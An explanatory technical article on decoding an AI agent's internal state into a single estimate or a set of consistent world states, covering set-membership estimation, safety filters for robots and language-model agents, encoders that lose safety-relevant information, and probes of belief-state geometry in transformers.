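# Decoding an AI agent's internal state: one estimate of the world or every state consistent with it

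## What is a decoder from an agent's internal state to the world?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information and chooses actions over many steps, for example to steer a car or fill a shopping cart for a user. It chooses each action from its internal state, a representation of its situation that it builds from sensor or text inputs. A state decoder maps this internal state back to the condition the world is in, or to the conditions the world might be in. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent is safe by reasoning about its internal state needs such a map, because the harms they want to prevent, such as a car hitting a wall or a bank account being emptied, happen in the world.

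An agent's internal state can be consistent with several states of the world. A decoder can return all of them or a single estimate, and using a single estimate makes the formulas shorter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for runtime guardrails around language-model agents, uses a single estimate and explains the choice in a footnote.

### From the world to the internal state

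The world state, written $s$, is the true condition of everything that matters to the task. For a car, it includes position, heading, speed and whatever is around the next bend. For a shopping agent, it includes the contents of the cart and the user's bank balance. If the agent's job is to assist a person, then for Pandya and colleagues $s$ also includes that person's state of mind, such as how much risk they tolerate.

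The agent never sees $s$ directly. It receives observations, written $o$, that each describe only part of $s$. The driving agent that Pandya and colleagues study reads a short paragraph of text. In their sample prompt, the goal is 90 m down the track and the first obstacle is 26.06 m away, 33.7 degrees to the left. Their shopping agent reads a text outline of a web page, with a line for each button, heading and price. The sample page lists a case of ginger ale at $68.50, but it shows no amount next to the heading for estimating shipping and tax, and it doesn't include the user's bank balance.

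A single observation is often too little to act on. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where many corridors look the same. If the robot maps only its latest observation to an action, it does the same thing in all of those corridors. It does better if it uses its history, the record of its past observations and actions.

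That record grows with every step, so the agent compresses it with a map called the encoder. The encoder's output is the internal state, written $z$ (many papers call it the latent state). In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), the agent computes a new $z$ at each step from the old $z$, its latest action and the latest observation. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the world state.) The simplest design keeps a fixed window of recent observations and actions and drops everything older.

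Pandya and colleagues use a window of this kind. Their internal state at time $t$ is

$$z_t = \mathcal{E}(o_{t-H:t},\ a_{t-H:t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, $a$ stands for the agent's actions and $H$ is the number of past steps that the encoder takes in. For a language model, $H$ can be the length of the context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once. In the driving task $z$ is an array of 370 by 1,024 numbers, which encodes the paragraph about obstacles and distances. No entry in it carries the label "distance to the wall". The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against assuming that an internal state equals the physical state, and describes it as a learned statistic of the history, which may be adequate for one question and inadequate for another.

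### From the internal state back to the world

The failure set $F$ is the set of world states that count as harm. Pandya and colleagues define it over outcomes in the world, not over the text that the agent reads or writes. In one of their examples, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so $F$ contains every world state in which the balance is below that cost. The safety margin $\ell_F(s)$ in this example measures how far the balance is above or below the cost of living. If the cost of living is $2,000, a balance of $2,300 has a margin of 300, and a balance of $1,900 has a margin of −100.

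So failure is a property of $s$ while the agent decides on the basis of $z$. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ closes the gap. With it, Pandya and colleagues define the safe set, the internal states from which the agent can stay out of trouble indefinitely:

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z_0 : \exists \pi,\ \forall \tau \ge 0,\ \mathcal{D}(z_\tau) \notin F \,\}.$$

An internal state $z_0$ belongs to $\Omega^*$ if some policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions from internal states, keeps the decoded state $\mathcal{D}(z_\tau)$ outside $F$ now and at every later time $\tau$. This condition constrains only the decoded state, so what it implies for the world depends on how $\mathcal{D}(z_\tau)$ relates to the true world state $s$ at time $\tau$.

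As written, $\mathcal{D}$ returns one world state. The footnote attached to the formula concedes that in general it could return a set, since "one latent state can imply multiple real states due to the agent's uncertainty". The condition would then read

$$\mathcal{D}(z_\tau) \cap F = \varnothing,$$

which means that none of the decoded states may be a failure. Pandya and colleagues keep the single estimate, they explain, to streamline the exposition. They add that the set-valued case corresponds to a minimax safety value function, a well-studied object in control theory that measures the best an agent can secure against the worst case.

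Single-estimate safety requires the one decoded state to be outside $F$, while all-states safety requires this of every state in the consistent set. The consistent set contains all the world states that could be true given the agent's internal state and what its designers know about how the world changes. Suppose the shopping agent saw the bank balance last week and has no record of what the user has spent since. A single-estimate decoder might return $2,300. A set-valued decoder would return every balance consistent with the agent's information, perhaps $1,900 to $2,700, and part of that range is in $F$.

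A standard method for computing such a set, described in LaValle's (2020) *Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, part of his textbook on planning, starts with all the states the world could initially have been in. After each action, it replaces each state with every state the action could have led to from there. It then removes the states that could not have produced the new observation. In LaValle's example, the world has three states, 0, 1 and 2. An action moves the state up by one or, by chance, two, wrapping from 2 back to 0. The sensor returns the state plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. If the agent initially knows only that the state is 0 or 2, all three states are possible after the action. A sensor reading of 3 then rules out state 0, because the error is never larger than 2. The consistent set is now {1, 2}, and further reasoning cannot shrink it without another observation.

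LaValle's recipe uses the full history. An agent that has discarded part of its history can have a larger consistent set, because states that the lost observations ruled out become possible again. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses the word fiber for all the states that an encoder maps to one internal state. The consistent set is the part of the fiber that the world could have reached.

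Both ways of decoding are much older than language models. In the introduction to the same chapter, *Sensors and Information Spaces*, LaValle (2020) says the classical approach in robotics is to estimate the state, pretend that no uncertainty remains, and then "prove (or hope)" that the plan works despite estimation errors. He prefers to study planning over what the agent knows, without estimating the state. Kaelbling and colleagues had already considered letting the agent keep only the most probable world state and concluded that this is not sufficient in general. Their robot might be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, without knowing which. They instead have the agent keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every world state. A belief state holds more information than a set of consistent states because it also ranks the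 possibilities. But computing one requires perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics, as Sinha and Mahajan point out, and few people have that for a web shop or a busy road.

### A year earlier, a set

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the 2025 framework's six authors, treats the AI's internal state as an information state. This state implicitly encodes $\hat{S}(z)$, the set of world states that are possible given what the AI currently knows, and a second set of the human user's possible mental states. The paper does not single out one member as the estimate.

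Besides the true failure set, they define an inferred failure set over internal states, which contains every $z$ in which the AI assesses that the system *may* be in failure. They do this because an agent can check the true failure set directly in some settings but not in others. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that has made a racist remark may have no way of detecting how the remark affected the reader. If an internal state counts as a failure as soon as harm is possible, the requirement to avoid such states looks like all-states safety in other notation, although their formula leaves the link to $\hat{S}(z)$ implicit.

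One assumption in the 2024 paper does not necessarily hold in the 2025 one. Sinha and Mahajan require an information state to predict the next reward, and its own next value, as well as the complete history would. They give a fixed window of recent observations as a simple example of an internal state that may not pass this test, and an encoding of the last $H$ steps is such a window. A language-model agent whose window no longer includes an early warning still has an internal state, and that state is still consistent with some set of world states, but it may be a poor basis for working out the next set.

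### Other things called decoders

The word "decoder" has at least two other common meanings in machine learning, and papers on agent safety often use one of them. In a language model, the decoder is the output stage, which turns the internal state into words, so it maps $z$ to an action. Bajcsy and Fisac use the word this way when they describe a generative model as an encoder followed by a decoder and identify the decoder with the policy that proposes actions. Pandya and colleagues also mean generating text, token by token, when they write about "decoding" in their training recipe.

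An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers also call the rebuilding half a decoder, and it maps $z$ to an observation. Even a perfect decoder of this kind recovers only what the camera recorded, so it can reproduce every pixel of a bend in the road and give no information about the lorry parked behind it.

A state decoder maps $z$ to a world state, including the lorry, or to a set of such states. It does not have to be a piece of software. In the work of Pandya and colleagues, the decoder appears only in the definitions, and a simulator that holds the true state supplies the safety margin directly during training.

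### Safety filters, and why the future counts

The condition in $\Omega^*$ ranges over all future times because failure can become unavoidable well before it happens. Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate this with a car that drives fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no collision at that instant, but it can carry the car past the point where braking could still prevent one.

Some numbers make this concrete. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If it is 50 m from the queue when it starts to brake, it comes to rest with 10 m to spare. If it is 30 m away, it has not hit anything yet, so its current state lies outside $F$. It will still reach the queue at 10 m/s even with the brakes full on, and if there is nowhere to swerve the state lies outside the safe set. Pandya and colleagues capture the difference with a safety value function,

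$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell_F(s_t),$$

the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it tries as hard as it can to avoid failure. For the car at 50 m the value is 10. The safe set is the set of internal states with $V \ge 0$. In this formula they set $s_t$ equal to $\mathcal{D}(z_t)$, so the estimate and the true state share one symbol and cannot come apart on paper.

A safety filter uses the safe set while the agent is running. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many versions that control engineers have built for robots and vehicles. A filter has a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. The fallback policy pursues safety and ignores the task. The monitor scores whether a proposed action would still leave the fallback able to prevent failure. The intervention scheme allows the action if the score is good and otherwise replaces it, in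 the simplest version with the fallback's action. A guardrail that only blocks bad outputs offers no replacement, and refusing to act can itself cause a failure, as when an agent refuses to steer while its car is closing on an obstacle.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that, for filters of this type, if the agent starts in an internal state that the monitor rates as safe under the fallback policy, the interaction never enters the inferred failure set. This holds for any task policy and for any human behaviour within the bounds the designers assumed. But the guarantee concerns internal states, and the filter's monitor and fallback policy both take $z$ as input. If a safe and an unsafe world state share one $z$, the filter makes the same decision in both. *Physical AI* (2026), which reviews filters for robots and other physical machines, therefore lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty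 bounds as a requirement for a filter, alongside a correct optimisation.

### A car at a fork

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a fork in the road. An obstruction blocks the entrance to one branch, and the other branch is clear. The agent driving the car has its position, its speed, a map of the road and a notice that exactly one branch is closed, but nothing in its internal state indicates which one.

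The car brakes at 5 m/s², so, as before, it needs 40 m to stop. It can choose either branch until it is 15 m from the fork.

Two world states fit the agent's internal state as the car approaches the fork. The obstruction is on the left in $s_L$ and on the right in $s_R$, and the car's position and speed are the same in both. The failure set $F$ contains the states in which the car has run into the obstruction, so neither $s_L$ nor $s_R$ is a failure before the car reaches the fork. A set-valued decoder returns $\{s_L, s_R\}$, while a decoder that returns a single estimate has to choose one of the two.

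## Why can one internal state match several states of the world?

The agent driving towards the fork doesn't know which branch is blocked, and this could have happened in several ways. Perhaps the road sign said only that one branch was closed. Perhaps it named the left branch, and the encoder kept "closed" but lost "left". The agent may have read the full sign two kilometres back, in text that has since dropped out of its window. Or it may still have that text, but a road crew has since moved the barrier. Both $s_L$ and $s_R$ remain possible in each case, but the remedies differ. A better encoder helps only if the sign named the side, and a longer memory doesn't help once the crew has moved the barrier.

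### What the sensor misses and what the encoder drops

Many states of the world can produce the same sensor reading. An opaque bottle looks the same to a camera whether it is full or empty. The shopping agent's page outline has the same text however much money the user has in the bank. Measurement error has a similar effect. If a distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m, a reading of 61 m fits every distance from 58 to 64 m.

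Write $g(s)$ for the reading that the sensor produces in world state $s$. The encoder takes this reading and returns the internal state, so the whole pipeline from world to internal state is $\Phi(s) = \mathcal{E}(g(s))$. In this notation, the fiber of an internal state $z$ is

$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{\, s : \Phi(s) = z \,\}.$$

If the encoder reads a history, $s$ has to include the past states that produced it. The sensor also has fibers, each containing all the states that give the same reading.

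*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that every fiber of the pipeline (the set of world states that produce the same internal state $z$) is a union of fibers of the sensor (the sets of world states that give the same reading). If two states give the same reading, the encoder receives the same input for both and must return the same $z$. The encoder can therefore merge sensor fibers but can't split one between two internal states.

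Suppose the barrier at the fork is on the left or the right, and the road is either dry or covered in black ice, which the car's camera can't detect. That makes four world states. The camera sorts them into two fibers, one for each side, and each contains a dry state and an icy one. An encoder that discards which side the barrier is on merges the two into a single fiber with all four states. A better encoder would separate left from right, but no encoder that works from this camera can separate dry from icy.

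In one experiment in the same paper, the encoder is at fault. A simulated ball rolls through a U-shaped maze, and in each episode a block occupies one of the maze's free cells. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images that show the block. The test uses 600 pairs of scenes. Only the block's position differs within a pair, so the same push to the ball causes a collision in one scene but not in the other.

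The encoder of the world model, a learned model that predicts how the internal state changes with each action, gave the two scenes of a pair almost the same internal state. The median distance between them was about 0.00001 of the median distance between dangerous scenes from different pairs. The ratio was 0.88 for a second encoder, which the experimenters trained only on labels that marked pushes as safe or dangerous. Adding the same labels to the world model's own training raised its ratio only to 0.011. These figures come from one maze and one world model, so they are weak evidence of how often encoders miss an obstacle. But they show that an encoder can miss one that is in plain view, and that a second encoder can recover it from the same images. If the block had been hidden from the camera, the second encoder could not have recovered it. If an internal state doesn't distinguish safe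 scenes from dangerous ones, a filter that must stop every dangerous push has to stop harmless ones too.

### Why learning to predict is not enough

It may seem odd that a world model would lose the block, since anything that predicts the ball's path ought to need it. The explanation lies in what the training rewards. In a common design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, an encoder and a predictor $P$ learn together to make the error

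$$\| P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \|^2$$

small. The target $z_{t+1}$ is itself an output of the encoder. Training can therefore reduce the error by improving the predictions, or by making the internal state easier to predict.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) notes that an encoder that returns the same constant for every image has zero prediction error but retains nothing about the world. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tests a world model without the part of the training that prevents this. The model's prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but its success rates on four control tasks also fell, from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. The paper offers these rates as an illustration, and most of them come from a single set of 50 episodes.

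Designers usually add a training term that forces the internal states to spread out. This rules out a constant encoder, which gives every state of the world the same internal state. But Toso, LeCun and colleagues prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) that the encoder can still lose some information about the world while keeping the rest. They study linear systems, whose state splits into modes, the directions along which a deviation grows or shrinks over time. A mode is unstable if the deviation grows unless a controller corrects it.

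Suppose, for example, that a system has two coordinates and that, without any control, the first doubles at every step and the second halves. If the encoder keeps only the second, the predictor can be exactly right, because that coordinate's next value is always half its present one. If the second coordinate varies enough in the training data, the encoder can also rescale it to have the spread that the extra term requires. Both parts of the training objective are then at their minimum, yet the internal state contains no information about the coordinate that doubles. A deviation of 0.01 in that coordinate grows to 10.24 after ten steps, while the internal state shrinks towards zero as if the system were settling down.

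The theorem proves only that such systems and data exist, not that training will always lead to this outcome. But Toso and colleagues also trained encoders on two linear examples, one of them a simplified cartpole (a cart that balances a pole), and the controllers they built on the resulting internal states failed to stabilise either system.

The prediction error doesn't depend on the failure set, so training the encoder to reduce it won't necessarily preserve the information needed for safety. Learning to predict rewards doesn't guarantee this either, because, as *Towards Safe World Models* notes, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose the safe action.

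Toso and colleagues propose a further training objective: the model must reconstruct the agent's actions from the internal states at the start and end of a short interval. They prove, again for linear systems, that if the reconstruction is exact, the encoder can't have discarded any direction that the actions can reach within that interval. This helps with a pole that the cart must keep upright, but much less with an obstacle. The world model in the maze experiment was trained with this objective and still lost the block, probably because pushing the ball doesn't move the block, so the pushes can be reconstructed without it. The agent's actions don't move the barrier at the fork either.

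### Short memories and old records

An encoder with a window of $H$ steps returns the same internal state $z$ for any two histories that agree over those steps, even if they differ earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a hypothetical robot heading toward an obstacle that is no longer in view. Once the robot has no record of where the obstacle is, its planner can choose a route that looks clear but leads into the obstacle, and a delay in carrying out commands can then leave the robot too little time to stop.

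Even an agent that forgot nothing would have records that go out of date, like the shopping agent's record of last week's bank balance. How quickly this happens depends on what the record describes. A road map may stay accurate for years, but a pedestrian's recorded position may be accurate for only a second or so. If the agent knows how fast something can change, it can turn an old record into a range of possible current values. For example, if it last saw a pedestrian 3 s ago and the pedestrian walks no faster than 2 m/s, they are now within 6 m of where they were.

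### How history and dynamics narrow the set

The fiber leaves out the robot's history and the dynamics that limit where it can go next. Suppose the office robot sees a corridor that looks the same on every floor, so all of those corridors are on one fiber. If the robot was on the fourth floor ten seconds ago and has not used a lift or the stairs, only the fourth-floor corridors are in the consistent set, provided that the robot's internal state records where it was or its designers know.

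Control engineers worked out how to do this systematically in the 1960s, under the name set-membership estimation. They assume no probabilities, only bounds: the initial state lies in a known set, and so does every disturbance and every measurement error. Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, showed that the set of possible states at one step depends only on the set at the previous step and the new observation. The agent therefore never has to go back over its whole history. In the notation used here,

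$$S_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, a_t, w) : s \in S_t,\ w \in W \,\} \,\cap\, \{\, s : s \text{ could have produced } o_{t+1} \,\},$$

where $f$ gives the next world state, $w$ is a disturbance and $W$ is the set of disturbances that the designers allow for. These are the two steps of LaValle's method in one formula: the first half pushes the old set through the dynamics, and the second half keeps what the new observation allows.

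Suppose an agent drives a car at a constant 20 m/s towards a lorry that is manoeuvring in the road. The lorry can move up to 2 m towards or away from the car each second, so the distance shrinks by 18 to 22 m each second. The distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m. At the start, the agent knows the lorry is 95 to 105 m away.

| Time | Set after the movement | Sensor reading | Set after the reading |
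|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | | 95 to 105 m |
| 1 s | 73 to 87 m | 85 m | 82 to 87 m |
| 2 s | 60 to 69 m | 61 m | 60 to 64 m |
| 3 s | 38 to 46 m | none (fog) | 38 to 46 m |

At 2 s the reading alone allows any distance from 58 to 64 m. The earlier reading of 85 m rules out everything below 60 m, because the lorry was at least 82 m away a second before. An agent that had forgotten that earlier reading would have to include 58 to 60 m as well. At 3 s there is no reading, so the set of possible distances grows from 4 m wide to 8 m. The car needs 40 m to stop, so even if the lorry now stands still, the set includes some distances at which the car can stop in time and some at which it can't. A reading of 43 m would have ruled out the distances that are too short.

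The set is certain to contain the true state only if the bounds are right. If the sensor had returned 75 m at 2 s, that reading would have allowed distances from 72 to 78 m, while the dynamics would have allowed only 60 to 69 m. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. But a false assumption can also go undetected. If the lorry moves faster than the designers thought possible, the readings can stay compatible with the wrong set for some time.

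With one distance to track, the set is an interval that two numbers describe, but with many variables its exact shape can be very complicated. Schweppe, also writing in 1968, was motivated by the problem of tracking a target that tries to evade the tracker. He called the state estimate a set rather than a single vector. Since the smallest such set is usually impractical to calculate, he replaced it with an ellipsoid that always contains the true state. The ellipsoid also includes some states that the exact set excludes, so it is a more cautious estimate.

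Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) found that the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid if the designers bound the total energy of all the disturbances and errors together. The equations for its centre are those of the Kalman filter, the standard method for calculating a single best estimate under random noise. A designer who keeps only the centre therefore has the familiar single estimate and loses the other possible states. Separate limits at each moment, such as the 3 m in the example, are more realistic, as Bertsekas and Rhodes say. In general, no finite list of numbers describes the exact set under such limits, so they too use an ellipsoid that contains it.

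### States that stay alike over time

Some ambiguity goes away as the agent makes more observations. An agent can't tell a car's speed from one reading of its position, but it can estimate the speed from two readings a second apart. Control theorists call a system observable if finitely many observations are enough to recover its initial state. In a system that isn't observable, the agent can't tell some starting states apart, however long it watches.

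Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, call two starting states indistinguishable if they lead to the same internal state at every later moment while the agent follows its own policy. The classical definition for nonlinear systems, from Hermann and Krener in 1977, is stricter, since the outputs must agree under every input the agent could apply. For example, a driver who moves to the outer lane before the fork may be able to see past the bend and find the barrier. If the agent's policy never changes lane, $s_L$ and $s_R$ can remain indistinguishable all the way to the fork, even though an action available to the agent would have distinguished them. This can't happen in linear systems, because if any input separates two states, every input does.

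Mootz and colleagues give an example with a simulated cartpole. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its angle, its angular speed and the force on the cart, so the internal state is perfectly predictable and the controller works from it alone. They started two runs with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart was at the centre of the track. In the other, it was 1.5 m from the centre and moving at 0.5 m/s. The internal states were identical throughout, but the carts ran past opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 s and the second after 1.8 s.

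Both $z$ and the model's prediction error were the same throughout the two runs, so neither a longer memory of $z$ nor a check on the error would have told the runs apart. Mootz and colleagues prove that for some systems with such a hidden direction, no safety certificate based on the internal state can exist. Hidden differences that die out by themselves are less of a problem, and control theorists call a system detectable if all of its hidden differences die out this way.

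### Robots that could not feel heat or weight

Set-membership estimation assumes that somebody has listed the variables. The agent in the lorry example doesn't know the distance, but distance is one of its variables. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out that a learned internal state may not contain a variable at all, in which case the agent can't represent its uncertainty about that variable. They studied the consequences with a robot arm and two kitchen tasks.

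Observations can fall short in two ways. In an estimation gap, they don't reveal whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations aren't enough to foresee it.

Kim and colleagues designed the first task so that the wax's temperature would be hard to estimate from colour images alone. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax was not to get hotter than 72 °C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and in each they trained a safety filter with its own fallback policy. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. With both kinds of image, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

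The colour-only model had not learned what lifting the pan does. When the experimenters had it imagine the outcomes of recorded actions, it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, but the colour-only model predicted a failure. Training a fallback policy on such predictions does little to favour lifting.

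To measure how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$ ("safe" or "unsafe"), Kim and colleagues use mutual information,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains after the observation. They divide by $H(Y)$, so that 0 means the observation reveals nothing and 1 means it settles the matter. In practice they estimate a lower bound, by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. For the wax, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this gap. The classifier for colour images gave the right label 87% of the time, which sounds respectable, but most of the moments were safe. When the two labels count equally, its accuracy was 62.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

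This measure would have missed the problem in the second task, where the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate and the bottle was either empty or full of rice. A spill counted as a failure, and colour images scored 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see. But the images didn't show beforehand whether the bottle held any rice. The world model also took in only three recent frames, so it would have kept no record of somebody filling the bottle a minute earlier, even if the camera had filmed it. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake only once.

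To test for such prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues give the world model a few real frames, let it predict the next stretch without further input, and compare the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. Averaged over all samples, the two rice models performed almost equally well, because most cases are easy. When the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time in the rice task, and the one with infrared was right about 94% of the time in the wax task.

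They also built a simulated version of the wax problem, in which a vehicle drives over a hot area and must not overheat. In the colour images, the vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the area. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter drove it out in time. The colour-only filter's internal state represented failure only as looking burnt, and by that measure the filter did well.

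Better training closed part of the gap in the wax task. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But its colour images contained no more information about the present temperature than before (a score of 0.15), as expected if the encoder can't split a sensor fiber. The filter seems to have learned that lifting is the better action without learning when it is needed. It intervened earlier on average than the filter with infrared, and at much more variable temperatures.

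For the rice, they kept the same models and changed the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They set it from 50 recorded spills using conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. If new spills are statistically like the recorded ones, the filter lets through about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. To do this, the colour-only filter had to intervene whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, while the filter with touch could wait until 24%.

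Both filters were designed to be equally safe, and with a full bottle each let the arm pour in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which can't spill anything, the filter with touch let it pour in only 60% of trials, and the colour-only filter in 18%. The colour-only filter stopped more of these harmless pours because it couldn't distinguish an empty bottle from a full one.

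## What is lost when the decoder returns a single state?

Two states of the world, $s_L$ and $s_R$, fit the internal state of the agent driving towards the fork. If a decoder returns only one state, the state it returns depends mostly on how its designers trained it, and a common way of training gives a state that is neither $s_L$ nor $s_R$.

### How engineers build decoders

Many world models have a reconstruction head, which usually learns to rebuild the camera image from the internal state, like the decoder in an autoencoder. If the training data come from a simulator that records the true state, the head can learn to output the state directly, for example the barrier's position in metres. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between each output and the recorded value, typically the squared difference.

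A probe is a small model that researchers fit to a trained network. They run the network on many inputs, save its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and label each set of activations with the fact they want to recover. Then they fit a map from the activations to the labels, often a linear regression $\hat{s} = Wz + c$, where $z$ is the activations, $\hat{s}$ is the estimated state, and the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ are fitted. A probe leaves the network unchanged, so researchers can use one on any model whose activations they can read. But like a reconstruction head, it needs training cases where the true state is known.

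The agent can also describe its situation in words, and a person or another program then translates the description into a world state. This suits language-model agents, whose internal state comes largely from text. A sentence can express doubt, as in "one branch is closed, but I don't know which", so a written description doesn't have to be a single estimate. It becomes one if the prompt allows only "left" or "right" as an answer.

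### Mean, most probable state, sample and worst case

Suppose the barrier is either 2 m to the left (−2 m) or 2 m to the right (+2 m) of the road's centre line and, given the agent's information, has a 70% chance of being on the left. A decoder can then return any of four single estimates.

| Estimate | Barrier position returned | What the estimate omits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.8 m | both real positions |
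| Most probable state | −2 m | the 30% chance that it is on the right |
| Random sample | −2 m in 70% of draws, +2 m in 30% | the position not drawn |
| Worst case | −2 m if the car plans to go left, +2 m if it plans to go right | how likely that position is |

A decoder that samples can do better if it runs repeatedly. In ten draws, the chance of never seeing the right-hand position is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. But a state with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 draws about 37% of the time, and a safety analysis may need that rare state.

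The worst case is the possible state with the lowest safety margin. At the fork, which position is worst depends on the car's plan. To find the worst case, a decoder has to search every state in the consistent set, or have a bound on that set, before it returns a single state.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

Take all the training cases that share an internal state $z$, and let $m$ be the average of the true states $s$ in those cases. The decoder must give the same output $\hat{s}$ for all of them. Its average squared error is

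$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\hat{s})^2 \mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-m)^2 \mid z\big] + (m-\hat{s})^2 .$$

This follows from writing $s-\hat{s}$ as $(s-m)+(m-\hat{s})$ and multiplying out the square. The cross term is $2(m-\hat{s})$ times the average of $s-m$, which is zero because $m$ is the average of $s$. The first term on the right is the variance of $s$, which the decoder can't change. The second term reaches its minimum, zero, when $\hat{s}=m$. The best output is therefore the conditional mean, the average of the true state given $z$. If the state has several coordinates, the same holds for each of them.

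Suppose the barrier was on the left, at −2 m, in half of the training cases with this $z$ and on the right, at 2 m, in the other half. The conditional mean is 0 m. A decoder that returns 0 m is always wrong by 2 m, so its average squared error is 4 m². A decoder that returns −2 m is exactly right half the time and wrong by 4 m the other half, so its average squared error is 8 m². Training to minimize squared error therefore favors returning 0 m, even though the barrier is never there. If the barrier is 1 m wide and a traffic island 1.5 m wide separates the branches, the decoded barrier fits entirely on the island, and both branches look open.

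The mean can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the car has passed the fork and the agent no longer has a record of which branch it took. The car is safe in either branch, but the mean of the two possible positions is on the traffic island, which would be a collision.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the mean position already minimizes the squared error. Changing the target does help. The decoder can instead output two numbers, one for each branch, with each training case labeled (1, 0) if the barrier is on the left and (0, 1) if it is on the right. Squared error again leads to the mean, but the mean of these labels is (0.5, 0.5), the probability of each side. So the same training method keeps both possibilities when the target is a list of possible states instead of a position. A designer can still lose them afterwards by keeping only the larger number.

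These probabilities are frequencies in the training data. If road crews close the left branch more often in the city where the designers collected the data, a decoder with no other evidence will judge the left branch more likely to be closed everywhere.

### Does the network hold a point or a distribution?

Experiments since 2024 suggest that some networks' activations contain more than a single estimate, so a decoder that returns only one state would lose information. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, which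 is a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol.

In one of their examples, a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle and sees a 1 should assign a probability of two thirds to the fixed 1 and one third to the random digit. If the next symbol is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed one, and the observer then knows the position in the cycle.

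Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different process, with three hidden states, and calculated the ideal belief after every input sequence. They then fitted a linear probe from the network's 64 activations at the last layer to these beliefs. The ideal beliefs form an intricate fractal when plotted, and the probe recovered nearly the same fractal from the activations, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the probe returned the same average belief for every input, which is again the conditional mean when the activations carry no information about the target.

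A transformer learns only to predict the next symbol, so the probe might have found only those predictions. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the represented beliefs followed the distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The probe recovered the whole belief only from all the layers together, so a decoder attached to one layer would have missed part of it.

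These networks were tiny, and the processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs for its updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that partway through a network trained on the three-state process, the activations form a different fractal from that of the ideal beliefs. So what a decoder recovers depends on where in the network it reads the activations.

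Ordinary language models show something similar. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They invented 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with another one, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

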